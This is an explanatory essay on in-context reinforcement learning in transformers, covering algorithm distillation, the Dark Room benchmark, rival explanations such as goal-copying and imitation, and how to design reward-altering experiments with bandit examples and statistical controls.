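# Testing whether in-context reinforcement learning responds to reward by changing the rewards

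## How a sequence model can improve with or without learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Most tasks come in episodes, where each episode is one attempt and the environment resets before the next. The return is the total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the return.

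The policy is usually a neural network, and the algorithm improves it by adjusting its weights, or parameters. Some networks can improve without this adjustment. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, predicts what comes next in a sequence, and its context is the part of the sequence it can process at once. When the context holds the agent's own past observations, actions and rewards, the next action can depend on how earlier attempts went, so performance can improve from episode to episode. This improvement with fixed weights is called in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as solving new tasks by conditioning on context, such as their own histories of actions and observations, without parameter updates.

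The term "in-context reinforcement learning" describes a behaviour and leaves its cause open. The network may use the rewards to work out what to do differently, as the name suggests, but several simpler processes would produce a similar improvement. One way to tell them apart is to change the rewards in the context and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Algorithm distillation

The standard example comes from DeepMind, where Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, proposed copying a whole learning process into a transformer. They start from a change of perspective. Write everything that has happened to an agent up to step $t$ as a history,

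$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, o_t, a_t, r_t),$$

with $o$ for observations, $a$ for actions and $r$ for rewards. An agent in the middle of learning acts as it does because of this history. So a learning algorithm, seen from outside, is just a policy that depends on a very long history, long enough to span the updates by which the agent learned. And engineers already know how to copy a policy: train a network to predict the actions.

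Algorithm distillation (AD) does this in three steps. The experimenters first run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source algorithm, from scratch on each of many tasks, and save each run from its first clumsy attempts to its last competent ones. Then they train a transformer to predict every recorded action from the history that came before it, by minimising the negative log-likelihood

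$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right).$$

Here $n$ runs over the $N$ tasks, $t$ runs over the steps of each run, and $\theta$ is the transformer's weights. The loss is small when the transformer gives high probability to the action that the source algorithm took. Whole histories are too long for a transformer, so in practice it trains on stretches that cover several episodes. Finally, the experimenters freeze the weights, place the model in a new task with an empty context and let it act. Each new observation, action and reward enters the context, and once the context is full, the oldest entries drop out.

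The source algorithm gets better over its history, so the best prediction of its next action is usually the action of an agent slightly better than the one in the context. A model that has learned to make such predictions, and then acts on them, should keep improving gradually. Laskin and colleagues call what the model must learn a policy improvement operator.

Reward appears in the loss only to the right of the bar, as part of the input. Training pushes the model to predict the source algorithm's actions, not to achieve higher return, so the model will use the rewards only as far as they help it predict those actions. If another feature of the history predicts the actions equally well, the model can use that instead.

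### Dark Room and the comparison with experts

Most arguments about AD concern a small test environment, Dark Room. The agent moves on a 9 by 9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. At each step it can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. One of the 81 cells is an unmarked goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches that cell and 0 otherwise. After each 20-step episode, the agent returns to the centre of the room and the goal stays in the same cell. Each possible goal is a separate task.

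No cell is more than 8 steps from the centre, so an agent that knows where the goal is can reach it in every episode. But an agent that doesn't know cannot search 80 unexplored cells in 20 steps, and even a perfectly efficient search may need four episodes or more. Later versions often relax this step limit. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), an episode has as many steps as the room has cells, so the best strategy is to find the goal in the first episode by sweeping the whole room. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) still uses the environment, with a 10 by 10 room, 100 steps, 80 goals for training and 20 held out for testing.

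Laskin and colleagues also built harder, related tasks. One is a 17 by 17 room that gives its reward only once. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has 50 steps per episode to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations. In Watermaze, the agent must find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze that it sees as images. For the grid environments, they collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C, a standard algorithm that they ran with 100 copies of the agent in parallel. The distilled models improved in context in every environment. By the end, they matched RL², a method that trains a network directly to maximise return over several episodes, on the grids and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

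To find out whether the learning histories were responsible, the team trained a second kind of model by expert distillation (ED). The setup was the same, including contexts that span episodes and include rewards, but the training data came only from agents that had already mastered their task. The ED models' performance stayed flat or fell in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. It improved slightly only in Dark Key-to-Door, which Laskin and colleagues attribute to random starting positions that sometimes place the agent next to the key. They explain that ED models generally failed because experts never need to search, so the training data didn't cover the searching that a new task requires.

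They also varied the length of the context. Improvement first appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning took two to four episodes. That could mean 40 to 80 steps or 100 to 200, because the text says the test used Dark Room and the figure's caption says Dark Key-to-Door. Either way, the model needs information from earlier episodes to improve. We would expect this of a learning algorithm, but also of a model that only needs to remember where it last succeeded.

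### What a rising curve leaves open

In Dark Room one suspicion can go immediately. Suppose that the goal is equally likely to be in any cell and that the model ignores rewards altogether. Nothing else in the environment carries information about the goal, so the model's position $x_t$ is independent of the goal $g$, and whatever path it takes, its expected return over an episode is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} P(x_t = g) = \frac{20}{81} \approx 0.25,$$

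counting one point for each step on the goal. On the same count an agent that knows the goal, walks straight there and stays averages about 16.5. A model that starts with an empty context and climbs to near-optimal return over many random goals must therefore be using the rewards somehow. The open question there is how. In environments where something besides the reward gives the goal away, even this much does not follow from the curve.

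Laskin and colleagues take high return in Dark Room as a sign that the model has learned credit assignment (working out which past actions earned a reward), and success in the larger room with its single reward as a sign that it has learned to explore. Reinforcement learning algorithms do both, but a curve of return against episodes shows only that the model's actions got better.

Fast improvement doesn't show that a model is learning from reward. The distilled models improve in fewer steps than the source algorithm needed, which Laskin and colleagues present as a more data-efficient algorithm. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, thinks such results are nearly worthless as evidence of learning to learn. Someone who has watched a friend struggle with a video game for an hour can win quickly because the friend has already found out what works, but the watcher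 hasn't learned anything about how to learn games. Byrnes complains that researchers throughout the literature rarely distinguish learning to do a task from learning how to learn.

As a test, Byrnes proposes cutting off the training histories well before the source algorithm has finished improving, then checking whether the distilled model improves past the best performance it ever saw, as the source algorithm would have done if left running. In the comments on his post, a reader offered a counterexample, a model that trained on learning histories from a single control task and then adapted to quite different ones. Byrnes replied that the model had probably seen the source algorithm perform well later in training, beyond the part shown in the graph. The reader accepted this for that graph but still relied, with less confidence, on the evidence of transfer between tasks. Another commenter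 reported that a small network trained to imitate a bandit algorithm over 50 steps kept learning up to step 100. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is weak because it comes from an informal notebook experiment on a very easy problem.

### The goal-copying objection

In 2022, a critic of the paper offered the sharpest alternative explanation for Dark Room, based on how little the task demands. Once the context contains one rewarded visit, it contains the coordinates of the goal. The model can succeed by returning to where the last reward appeared, and wandering if there has been no reward. This goal-copying rule depends on the rewards, but it doesn't require planning or estimating the value of different actions, and it is useful only for returning to a fixed spot. The critic expected the real models to add a few refinements, such as acting clumsily when the attempts in the context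 look clumsy, or trying a different part of the room after an unsuccessful episode, but doubted that these would add up to a general algorithm.

Laskin and colleagues count 81 tasks in Dark Room and evaluate on randomly drawn ones, but the critic sees a single task with one coordinate that changes. Holding out some goals during training does not answer this objection, because a held-out goal is one more cell on a familiar grid and the copying rule works there too. The objection also applies to Dark Key-to-Door, although it looks more demanding. A slightly longer rule, "go to where the first reward came, then to where the second came", covers all 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. The best models trained on 1,212 and 2,424 of these combinations and did well on others, whereas models that trained on 18 or fewer showed no in-context learning on new tasks. But with 1,212 combinations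 on an 81-cell grid, each cell served as the key about 15 times on average, and as the door just as often.

The rule also explains the result on context length, arguably better than a general algorithm does. With a context of one episode, a rewarded visit is available only if it happened in the previous episode, and it drops out of the context as the new episode proceeds. A single episode without reward is therefore enough to lose the coordinates. With two to four episodes, the coordinates stay in the context through some failures. Longer contexts add little because there is nothing to know beyond the coordinates.

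According to the critic, expert distillation (ED) models did not learn the same copying rule because their training data gave them no reason to. Every expert episode reaches the goal, so the data contain no failed attempts that a model could learn to treat differently from successful ones. The critic guessed that an ED model picks a goal familiar from training and walks there repeatedly, even when it gets no reward. This account agrees with Laskin and colleagues that ED models fail to explore, and adds a reason why they would not respond to failure either. The explanation can be extended, because the previous path in an expert's history already leads to the goal, so repeating that path predicts the next action about as well as reading the reward does. When Laskin and colleagues filled the context with attempts from partly trained agents, the ED models improved slightly and then held that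 level, which is roughly what models that repeat the previous path would do.

So the comparison between AD and ED is weaker evidence than it looks. Learning histories differ from expert histories both in showing progress and in containing failures. A control with successes and failures in no particular order would separate the two differences. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* uses similar data, with 1,000 random and 1,000 expert trajectories for each goal, but for a different purpose.

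One reader replied to the critic by bringing up Watermaze, where the model receives small colour images and has to steer to a point in a continuous space. This is a fair point against the one-line version of the rule, because recognising a place from images and finding the way back takes more than copying two coordinates. It does not show that the model does anything beyond returning to the rewarded place. Another reader thought that a shortcut could explain much of the result while some distillation of an algorithm happens too, and asked how well the critic now believed transformers could do this if trained properly. The critic answered that not much had changed, since the tasks seem chosen so that one success in a short window reveals perfect play, and large environments with random outcomes would need far more experience than the window holds. A third reader found the paper unsurprising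 under either reading, because sequence models are decent at simulating all sorts of agents, including crude learners.

Some readers asked why a model that imitates learning histories doesn't learn as slowly as the source algorithm did. They suggested that repeating a good previous run might be so easy to learn that it outweighs everything else the model picks up, or that the way of sampling actions favours competent behaviour. Laskin and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They trained 100 copies of the agent together and saved each copy's history separately, so reward rises quickly within any single history. They also kept only every tenth episode from 2,000-episode runs with a single copy, and the model trained on these shortened histories learned much faster than the source algorithm. Either the transformer distilled a faster algorithm, or it reproduced the steeper rise in reward that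 it had seen in training.

### The other explanations

The most ambitious candidate is a general reward-driven algorithm. The model uses the rewards to identify which actions worked and changes its policy accordingly. The same procedure would also work where rewards vary in size or where the best behaviour is something other than returning to a place. A model that carries out such a procedure in its forward computation is a learned optimizer. Showing that a model depends on reward does not show that it is a learned optimizer, because goal-copying also depends completely on reward.

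Trajectory imitation means repeating or recombining past attempts because they are in the context, whatever they earned. In Dark Room, it can't lead to improvement when the context starts empty, but it can when the context was recorded from a half-trained agent. That agent has begun to head for the goal and linger near it, so its movements reveal the goal even if every reward is deleted. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with attempts at all levels from near-random to near-expert. The AD models improved on every one until they were close to optimal, and they improved faster when the starting attempts were better. Copying where the previous agent spent its time might account for part of that improvement.

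A model could also replay the usual rise from clumsy to skilled behaviour, since nearly all its training histories run in that direction. It may estimate from the context how far along the run is and then act a little more skilfully, as in the next stretch of a typical history. The model improves this way as episodes pass, whether or not they succeed. In Dark Room, this earns nothing by itself because of the 0.25 limit above. It can earn a good deal where some skills help in every version of the task, such as keeping a simulated body upright or giving answers in the right format.

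Finally, the model may recognise the task from observations in its context and apply a good policy it learned for that kind of task during training. Laskin and colleagues chose their environments to make this difficult. In Dark Room it is impossible without the reward, because the agent observes only its own coordinates. Watermaze excludes it less clearly, because the platform rises once the agent has found it, so the model may be able to tell from the images that the agent has arrived. When a task is described in words, the model will probably recognise it before doing anything else. The model can also recognise a task from the reward. In Dark Room, this is hard to distinguish from goal-copying, since one rewarded cell identifies the task completely.

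These processes can operate together. A model might replay a typical rise in performance until it receives a reward, and then copy the goal. Its performance curve would look like that of a learner that explores and then exploits.

Removing or altering the displayed rewards, the values written into the context, while the model acts would begin to separate these explanations. Laskin and colleagues did not run this experiment in either the main text or the fifteen appendices of their October 2022 preprint. They did test a bandit whose rewarding arms they swapped after training, but every reward it displayed was true. Two of the appendices describe related work. In one, the team hid a random share of the input during training to prevent overfitting, and found that hiding 30 to 50% worked best, but this affected all kinds of input alike. The other maps the model's attention, the weighting that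 a transformer gives to different parts of its context, across several past episodes, with the positive rewards marked. A model can attend to a stretch of its history for the positions and actions in it, so the maps do not show whether a different reward there would have led to a different action.

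## Writing down the predictions and setting up the test

Before changing any rewards, an experimenter should work out what each explanation predicts. A two-armed bandit is the easiest task to practise on, because it has only two actions (the arms) and nothing to observe. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose the context holds 20 past pulls. Arm A was pulled 15 times and returned 1 on 12 of them, while arm B was pulled 5 times and returned 1 once. The model has to choose which arm to pull next.

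### Twenty pulls, four sets of rewards

A model that follows reward has to estimate how often each arm pays. The usual Bayesian method begins with a uniform prior, the Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ payouts in $n$ pulls, the average of the updated distribution (the posterior) is

$$\hat p = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With the true rewards, this gives $13/17 = 0.765$ for A and $2/7 = 0.286$ for B. Inverting the rewards swaps the 1s and 0s, so A has 3 payouts and B has 4. Shuffling randomly reassigns the same thirteen 1s and seven 0s across the 20 pulls, so on average A gets 9.75 payouts and B gets 3.25. Setting every reward to zero leaves both arms with no payouts.

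An imitator chooses each arm as often as it appears in the context, so it picks A $15/20 = 75\%$ of the time regardless of the rewards. In the bandit, the goal-copying rule repeats the most recently rewarded arm and guesses if neither arm has been rewarded. If the pulls of the two arms come in random order, the last of the 13 rewarded pulls under the true rewards is of A with probability $12/13$. After inversion, 3 of the 7 rewarded pulls are of A, so the probability is $3/7$.

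| Displayed rewards | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Goal-copying rule picks A | Imitator picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 13/17 = 0.765 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 92% | 75% |
| Inverted | 4/17 = 0.235 | 5/7 = 0.714 | 43% | 75% |
| Shuffled (average) | 10.75/17 = 0.632 | 4.25/7 = 0.607 | 75% | 75% |
| All zero | 1/17 = 0.059 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 50% | 75% |

Some of these entries are easy to get wrong without doing the arithmetic. With all rewards set to zero, the estimates favour B, because fifteen failures for A are stronger evidence against it than five are against B. Deleting the rewards removes that evidence and leaves both estimates at 0.5. After shuffling, the copying rule picks A exactly as often as the imitator does, so shuffling alone cannot distinguish the two here.

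The nearly tied values of 0.63 and 0.61 are averages over all possible shuffles. In any single shuffle, one arm usually looks better, and A has the higher estimate in 59% of them. With only one shuffle per context, the results would mostly reflect chance, so each context needs many shuffles.

Under the other explanations, the model replays the usual rise from clumsy to skilled play or recognises the task from its observations, so it should make the same choice in all four rows, though not necessarily 75% A. If the choice changes between rows, the model is using the rewards, but the change doesn't show how it uses them.

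Reordering the pulls helps answer the second question. If the experimenter keeps each reward attached to its pull and changes only the order, the Bayesian estimates stay the same, but the copying rule may choose a different arm. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) recommends permuting the context for a similar reason, because a model that just follows the latest evidence can pass a test meant to show adaptation.

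This test only works on tasks where changing the rewards alone, with the actions held fixed, can change the best next action. *Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (Shen, Dai and Chen, 2026) uses a slightly looser condition. It calls a task feedback-informative if two histories can have the same observations but different past actions and rewards, and therefore different best next actions. The bandit meets the stricter condition because the true rewards favour A and the inverted ones favour B. Watermaze may not, because the images in the context could reveal the goal whatever the rewards are.

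### What the action counts give away

The imitator does better than guessing in this example, without using any rewards. Suppose the true payout rates are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B (invented numbers, used throughout this section). An agent that picks A with probability $p$ then earns $0.2 + 0.6p$ per pull on average. Guessing earns 0.50 and the imitator earns 0.65.

It can do this because the learner that made those 20 pulls had already begun to favour the better arm, so the action counts reflect what it had learned. This matters especially for AD models, because the most-pulled arm in a learning history is usually the better one. Training therefore encourages such a model to rely on the counts, even if it can also read the rewards. Changing the rewards may then have little effect simply because the counts carry the same information.

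The remedy is to collect some of the contexts with a random policy as well. In those contexts, both arms appear equally often on average, so the imitator drops to 0.50, while a reward-follower can still use the rewards to choose an arm. The counts can be uneven, as long as the arm that appears more often is chosen at random. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built bandit contexts this way for their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), a model that learns to predict the best action from past interactions. They drew the frequency of each arm at random and gave extra weight to one randomly chosen arm, so a frequent arm was no more likely to be a good one.

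Lopsided random contexts also expose imitation well. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, generated histories of a ten-armed bandit with a random policy, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and gave these histories to Gemma2 language models of different sizes. They sorted each choice into the most frequent action, the greedy action (the best-paying one tried so far) or anything else. The repeated action had a one in ten chance of being the best, yet the 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent action 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time and tended to choose the greedy action. The imitator in the table therefore describes the 2-billion-parameter model quite closely.

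A small response from an AD model is hard to interpret when the context comes from a random policy. In a 10 by 10 Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave their models past data from a random policy that had earned an average total reward of 1.1. The DPT achieved an average return of 61.5 on goals it had not trained on. An AD model did well with expert data but worse than the DPT with random data. Lee and colleagues explain that AD trains a model to improve on the policy in its context, which need not mean finding the best one. An AD model might therefore process every reward correctly and still choose an action only slightly better than the random policy's. This is a reason to test contexts from a learner too and report results for the two kinds separately.

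### Which reward to change and which to score

The experimenter changes the displayed reward but not the scored reward. For rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, inversion means displaying $r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r$ when the scored reward is $r$. With inverted rewards, a good reward-follower settles on arm B. Its displayed reward climbs towards 0.8, while its scored reward falls to 0.2, well below guessing. Plotting the displayed reward by mistake would reverse the result, because the agent would appear to be learning the task successfully.

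Both the scored reward and the displayed reward are worth recording, because a model that learns from inverted rewards should raise the displayed reward and lower the scored one. An imitator with the 20-pull context has a scored reward of 0.65 and a displayed reward of 0.35, and neither changes much as it continues.

When a test concerns a single next action, the experimenter can compare the probability the model gives to A under each set of rewards, without needing scores. This avoids the noise of sampling actions and then payouts.

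### Fixed contexts and closed loops

The bandit example is a fixed-context test, in which every condition has the same 20 pulls and only the displayed rewards differ. In a closed-loop test, the model acts repeatedly and its own attempts fill the context. Lee and colleagues tested their DPT both ways on five-armed bandits. When they gave it a fixed dataset and took its most probable action, it matched Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, and beat the simple method of choosing the arm with the highest average reward. When they started it with an empty context and sampled from its action probabilities for 500 steps, it explored about as well as the best hand-designed algorithms. The method for turning probabilities into actions is part of the set-up, so it has to be the same in all reward conditions.

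Closed-loop conditions soon stop being comparable. Suppose two runs both begin by pulling A and receiving a payout, but one context displays a 1 and the other, with inverted rewards, displays a 0. If the model responds to this difference, its second pull may differ between the runs, and the contexts then contain different actions as well as different rewards. By the fiftieth pull, the gap in score combines the direct effect of the displayed rewards with the effect of the actions the model took in response. This feedback can turn a slight response to reward into a large gap. It can also hide a response, for instance if random rewards make an overly cautious model try more arms, which raises its score.

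Imitation in a closed loop can look like learning. Suppose that an imitator starts with one pull of each arm, then chooses each arm with probability proportional to its own past pulls of that arm. Each pull of A makes another pull of A more likely. This process is known as Pólya's urn, and the long-run share of pulls that go to A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average share over many runs stays at one half, so imitation produces no improvement. But a single run often drifts towards one arm and stays near it, and half the time that arm is the better one, so a plot of a few selected runs would wrongly suggest that the imitator had learned.

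A fixed-context test avoids the drift, so it is better for finding out whether the displayed rewards change the next action. But it can't show whether the model searches for reward when it has none, or whether small responses add up to improvement over many episodes. Testing those requires a closed loop. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran both designs on language models in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. An experimenter can also combine the designs by running a closed loop with true rewards, saving the context at several points, then altering the rewards in copies of each saved context and measuring the next action. This uses contexts the model really produces and keeps the comparison exact.

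### Altering the rewards or retraining the model

An experimenter can also remove the rewards before training. *Vintix (2025)* trained a transformer on learning histories from simulated robot control, trained a second model without reward signals, and compared the two. *From Memories to Maps (2025)* instead took a model that had trained with rewards and set the reward to zero in every step of its context.

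These experiments test different things. Retraining without rewards shows how much rewards help this kind of training produce a model that improves. If the retrained model does just as well, something else in the histories was enough to predict the source algorithm's actions, but the original model may still depend heavily on reward because it was available and easy to use. If the retrained model does worse, we still won't know how the original would respond to a reward that is present but wrong.

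Altering the rewards at test time keeps the weights the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the input. It also takes almost no compute compared with retraining, which needs several models per condition because two training runs can differ by chance even with identical data. Its weakness is that the altered context may be unlike anything from training.

### Informative rewards in familiar contexts

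Changing the rewards can have no effect simply because the original rewards carried no information. In one set of environments, *From Memories to Maps* left out runs in which the model never found a reward while exploring, where setting the rewards to zero would have changed nothing. Early Dark Room episodes are often like this, with a reward of 0 at every step until the agent first finds the goal. Rewards in an expert's context also carry little information if nearly every step is rewarded.

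For rewards of 0 and 1, it is easy to calculate how much a shuffle changes. If $k$ of the $N$ displayed rewards are 1s, a random shuffle changes

$$\frac{2k(N-k)}{N}$$

of them on average. In the 20-pull bandit context, that is 9.1. In the larger version of Dark Room, where the goal pays exactly once per episode, a context of 80 steps might contain a single 1, and a shuffle then changes about two values. Those two values matter a great deal, though, because together they move the reward to a random step on the path. The shuffled context now points to a false goal. A model that follows reward should go there, so the experimenter ought to count visits to that cell as well as the fall in return.

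A more direct check is to run a simple learning program on the original and altered contexts and count how often its preferred action changes. Contexts where the preferred action stays the same cannot be used to distinguish a model that follows reward from one that imitates, and including them makes every model look less sensitive to reward than it is.

Changing the rewards also makes the test less like training. Lee and colleagues list several ways in which the two already differ: at test time the model visits different states, the tasks come from a different distribution, and the data in the context differ, especially when the model collects them itself. Reward interventions change the context data further. In Dark Room, inverted rewards are 1 on almost every step and 0 at the goal, a pattern found in no training history. If performance collapses, it may be because the model follows rewards,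 or just because it cannot handle such unfamiliar input.

False rewards are more useful if they could have been true. In Dark Room, the experimenter can pick another cell on the recorded path and write in the rewards the path would have earned with the goal there. The displayed rewards then fit a possible task, and a model that follows reward should head for that cell. Run and Ding suggest building training data on the same principle, using pairs of contexts with the same observations but different rewards. Changing the rewards this way works best with random paths, because a half-trained agent's path lingers around the old goal, which looks odd when the reward is somewhere else.

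Another control makes the rewards unfamiliar without making them wrong, for example by displaying 2 instead of 1 for every payout. The same arm is still better, so any drop in performance gives a rough estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

### The reference runs

A score under altered rewards is hard to interpret without other scores for comparison. The run with true rewards shows the improvement that needs explaining, and the run without context shows how well the model does without past attempts. In tasks with several steps, the run without context should clear earlier episodes but keep the current one, so that the model still has a record of what it has just done.

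For a distilled model, the source algorithm provides a further comparison, if the experimenter gives it the same altered rewards. Laskin and colleagues already used the source algorithm as a yardstick for their ten-armed bandit. They rescaled each score as

$$\frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{UCB}} - r_{\text{random}}},$$

so that random play scores 0 and their source algorithm, UCB, scores 1. But that UCB run had true rewards. If a model has really learned to do what UCB does, it should also respond to false rewards in the way that UCB responds to them, which isn't always what one would guess.

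UCB stands for upper confidence bound. A common version picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_a$ is its number of pulls and $t$ is the total number of pulls. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. In the 20-pull context it is 0.63 for A and 1.09 for B. With true rewards, A wins by 1.43 to 1.29. With all rewards at zero only the bonuses remain, and UCB picks B.

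The opposite method, the lower confidence bound (LCB), subtracts the same bonus and so favors arms that have been pulled many times. Thompson sampling draws a payout rate at random from each arm's posterior and picks the arm with the higher draw. The following are the chances that each algorithm picks A, calculated over every possible shuffle of the 20-pull context.

| Algorithm | True | Inverted | Shuffled | All zero |
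|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bayesian estimate | 100% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 99% | 1% | 52% | 27% |
| UCB | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| LCB | 100% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Imitator | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Of these four learners, only Thompson sampling falls to chance, or close to it, when its rewards are shuffled. UCB almost always chooses B, which it has hardly tried, and LCB almost always stays with A. A model that still chooses A after a shuffle could therefore be a cautious learner just as easily as an imitator. Inverting the rewards is the only change here that distinguishes the imitator from all four learners.

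The right reference depends on how the model was trained. Lee and colleagues found that their DPT's choices based on fixed data resembled Thompson sampling, while those of a version trained on contexts with more expert data resembled LCB. They also proved that, if the model fits its training distribution perfectly, a slightly modified DPT acts exactly like posterior sampling, which generalises Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps.

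Some source algorithms are harder to use as a reference. A3C, which produced the Dark Room histories, learns from actions that its own current policy takes, so it can't simply learn from a context that another agent filled. In a closed loop, the experimenter can run A3C in an environment that gives the altered rewards. The distilled model will still improve in fewer steps than A3C, so it is more useful to check whether the same alterations raise, lower or flatten both curves than to compare their speeds. A prompted language model has no source algorithm. Schmied and colleagues compared their model with UCB as an upper limit and random choice as a lower one, which gives a scale for the scores but doesn't predict how the model should respond to false rewards.

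### An index of reward dependence

The reference runs allow a simple index of how much of the improvement depends on correct rewards. Let $J$ be the average scored reward in a run. The index is the gain lost when the rewards are randomised, divided by the gain over no context:

$$I = \frac{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{randomised}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{no context}}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 20 with no context, 60 with true rewards and 50 with randomised ones. The context adds 40 points and randomising the rewards removes 10 of them, so $I = 10/40 = 0.25$. The other 30 points come from something in the context that randomising the rewards did not change. An index of 0 means the model scores as well with randomised rewards as with true ones, and an index of 1 means randomising removes the whole gain.

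*Ground-Truth Labels Matter (2022)* defines the same ratio for language models that learn from labelled examples in a prompt, comparing correct labels, random labels and no examples. It clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping seems unwise for rewards because it would hide cases where false rewards make the model do worse than it does with no context. For example, if the model with randomised rewards scores 10, the index is $50/40 = 1.25$, which clipping would reduce to 1.

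The index depends on more than whether a learner uses rewards. In the bandit example, with invented payout rates of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards randomised by shuffling, the 20-pull context gives an index of 0.17 for LCB, 0.81 for the highest-estimate rule, 0.96 for Thompson sampling and 1.94 for UCB. All four use the rewards in every decision, but their values differ because A appears three times as often as B, and the algorithms treat this imbalance differently once the rewards stop being informative.

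With ten pulls of each arm, 8 payouts from A and 2 from B, all four algorithms have an index of exactly 1. Nothing distinguishes the arms after a shuffle, so each algorithm picks A half the time and loses its whole gain. The imitator earns 0.50 with or without the context, so it has no gain to divide by. The index therefore has a clear meaning when contexts are balanced; otherwise, the model's index should be compared with the source algorithm's.

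The index is also unreliable when its denominator, the gain from context, is small. If a context raises the score only from 20 to 22, a one-point change from randomising the rewards gives an index of 0.5, which could easily be noise. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* illustrates a related danger. The tasks on which wrong labels made little difference were mostly ones the models could hardly do. An experimenter should establish that the context helps before asking how much of the help comes from reward.

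The same paper also varies the share of wrong labels and fits a line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. Across 17 datasets, the slope ranged from slightly negative to 0.815 points of accuracy per percentage point of correct labels, a spread that an average would hide. Similarly, randomising a quarter, half and three quarters of the rewards shows whether behaviour changes gradually as the information gets worse or suddenly as soon as anything looks unusual.

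In a closed loop, the index also depends on when the experimenter computes it, because a model with false rewards may fall behind early and catch up later. Run and Ding warn that average return can hide the interval in which an agent adapts, so the experimenter should report the full curves alongside any single number.

### Pairing, intervals and null results

Tasks differ in difficulty, which often affects scores far more than any reward intervention does. The analysis should therefore use the difference within each task, which is the score with true rewards minus the score with altered rewards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 40 tasks, that scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that randomising the rewards lowers the score by 3 points on average. If the drop varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% confidence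 interval for the average drop runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points. Treating the same data as two unrelated groups of 40 scores gives an interval from about −8 to 14, which includes zero, because the variation between tasks is no longer removed.

Repeated runs of one task don't count as extra tasks. Kwon and colleagues, who ran each task with three random seeds, average over the seeds first and then pair by task. They point out that pairing by seed instead averages away the variation between tasks and gives intervals that are too narrow. Runs of the same trained model are also related, because they share whatever peculiarities its training produced. Each curve that Laskin and colleagues plot comes from 100 runs, 20 for each of five trained models. We can learn a lot about those five models from 100 runs, but a claim about algorithm distillation in general rests on a sample of five.

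Their curves also have bands of one standard deviation, which show how much individual runs vary. Comparing reward conditions requires a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the average is estimated. Because the index is a ratio, the simplest way to get its interval is a bootstrap. The experimenter draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the conditions of each task together, recomputes the index, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If it is very wide, the gain over no context is probably too small to support an index.

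The interval matters most when an intervention seems to do nothing. Suppose that in two experiments the context raises the score by 20 points. Randomising the rewards lowers the score by 5 points in the first experiment, with an interval from −3 to 13, and by half a point in the second, with an interval from −1 to 2. Neither result is statistically significant, but the first is compatible with rewards accounting for anything from none to 65% of the gain, while the second limits them to about 10% (ignoring, for simplicity, the uncertainty in the 20 points). Only the second is evidence that the rewards hardly matter, and it still doesn't show that the effect is zero.

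Testing each task separately has the opposite problem. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 tests will produce about ten significant results even if no task responds to reward. Holm's correction guards against this by comparing the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. With only a few runs per task, though, these tests will also miss most real effects, so the main conclusion should rest on the paired comparison over all tasks. It helps to decide before the experiment how small an index would count as negligible, because someone who already has an answer in mind can judge almost any interval to be narrow enough.

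## Removing the reward

The most direct way to find out whether a model learns from reward is to take the reward away. An experimenter can delete the rewards from the context, set them all to zero, or train a new model that never receives any. People often call all of these "reward ablation", but they test different things, so the same model can look dependent on reward under one and unaffected under another.

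### Deleting, zeroing and retraining

Deleting the rewards shows what the model does with no feedback. This is easy in a language model's prompt, where the experimenter can leave out the reward field, as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) does in one condition. It is harder with the transformers that Laskin and colleagues trained, where each observation, action and reward is a separate entry in the sequence. During training, a reward always came between an action and the next observation. Without the rewards, every later entry moves to an earlier position, and a context of the same length covers one and a half times as many steps. If performance falls, the unfamiliar format may be the cause.

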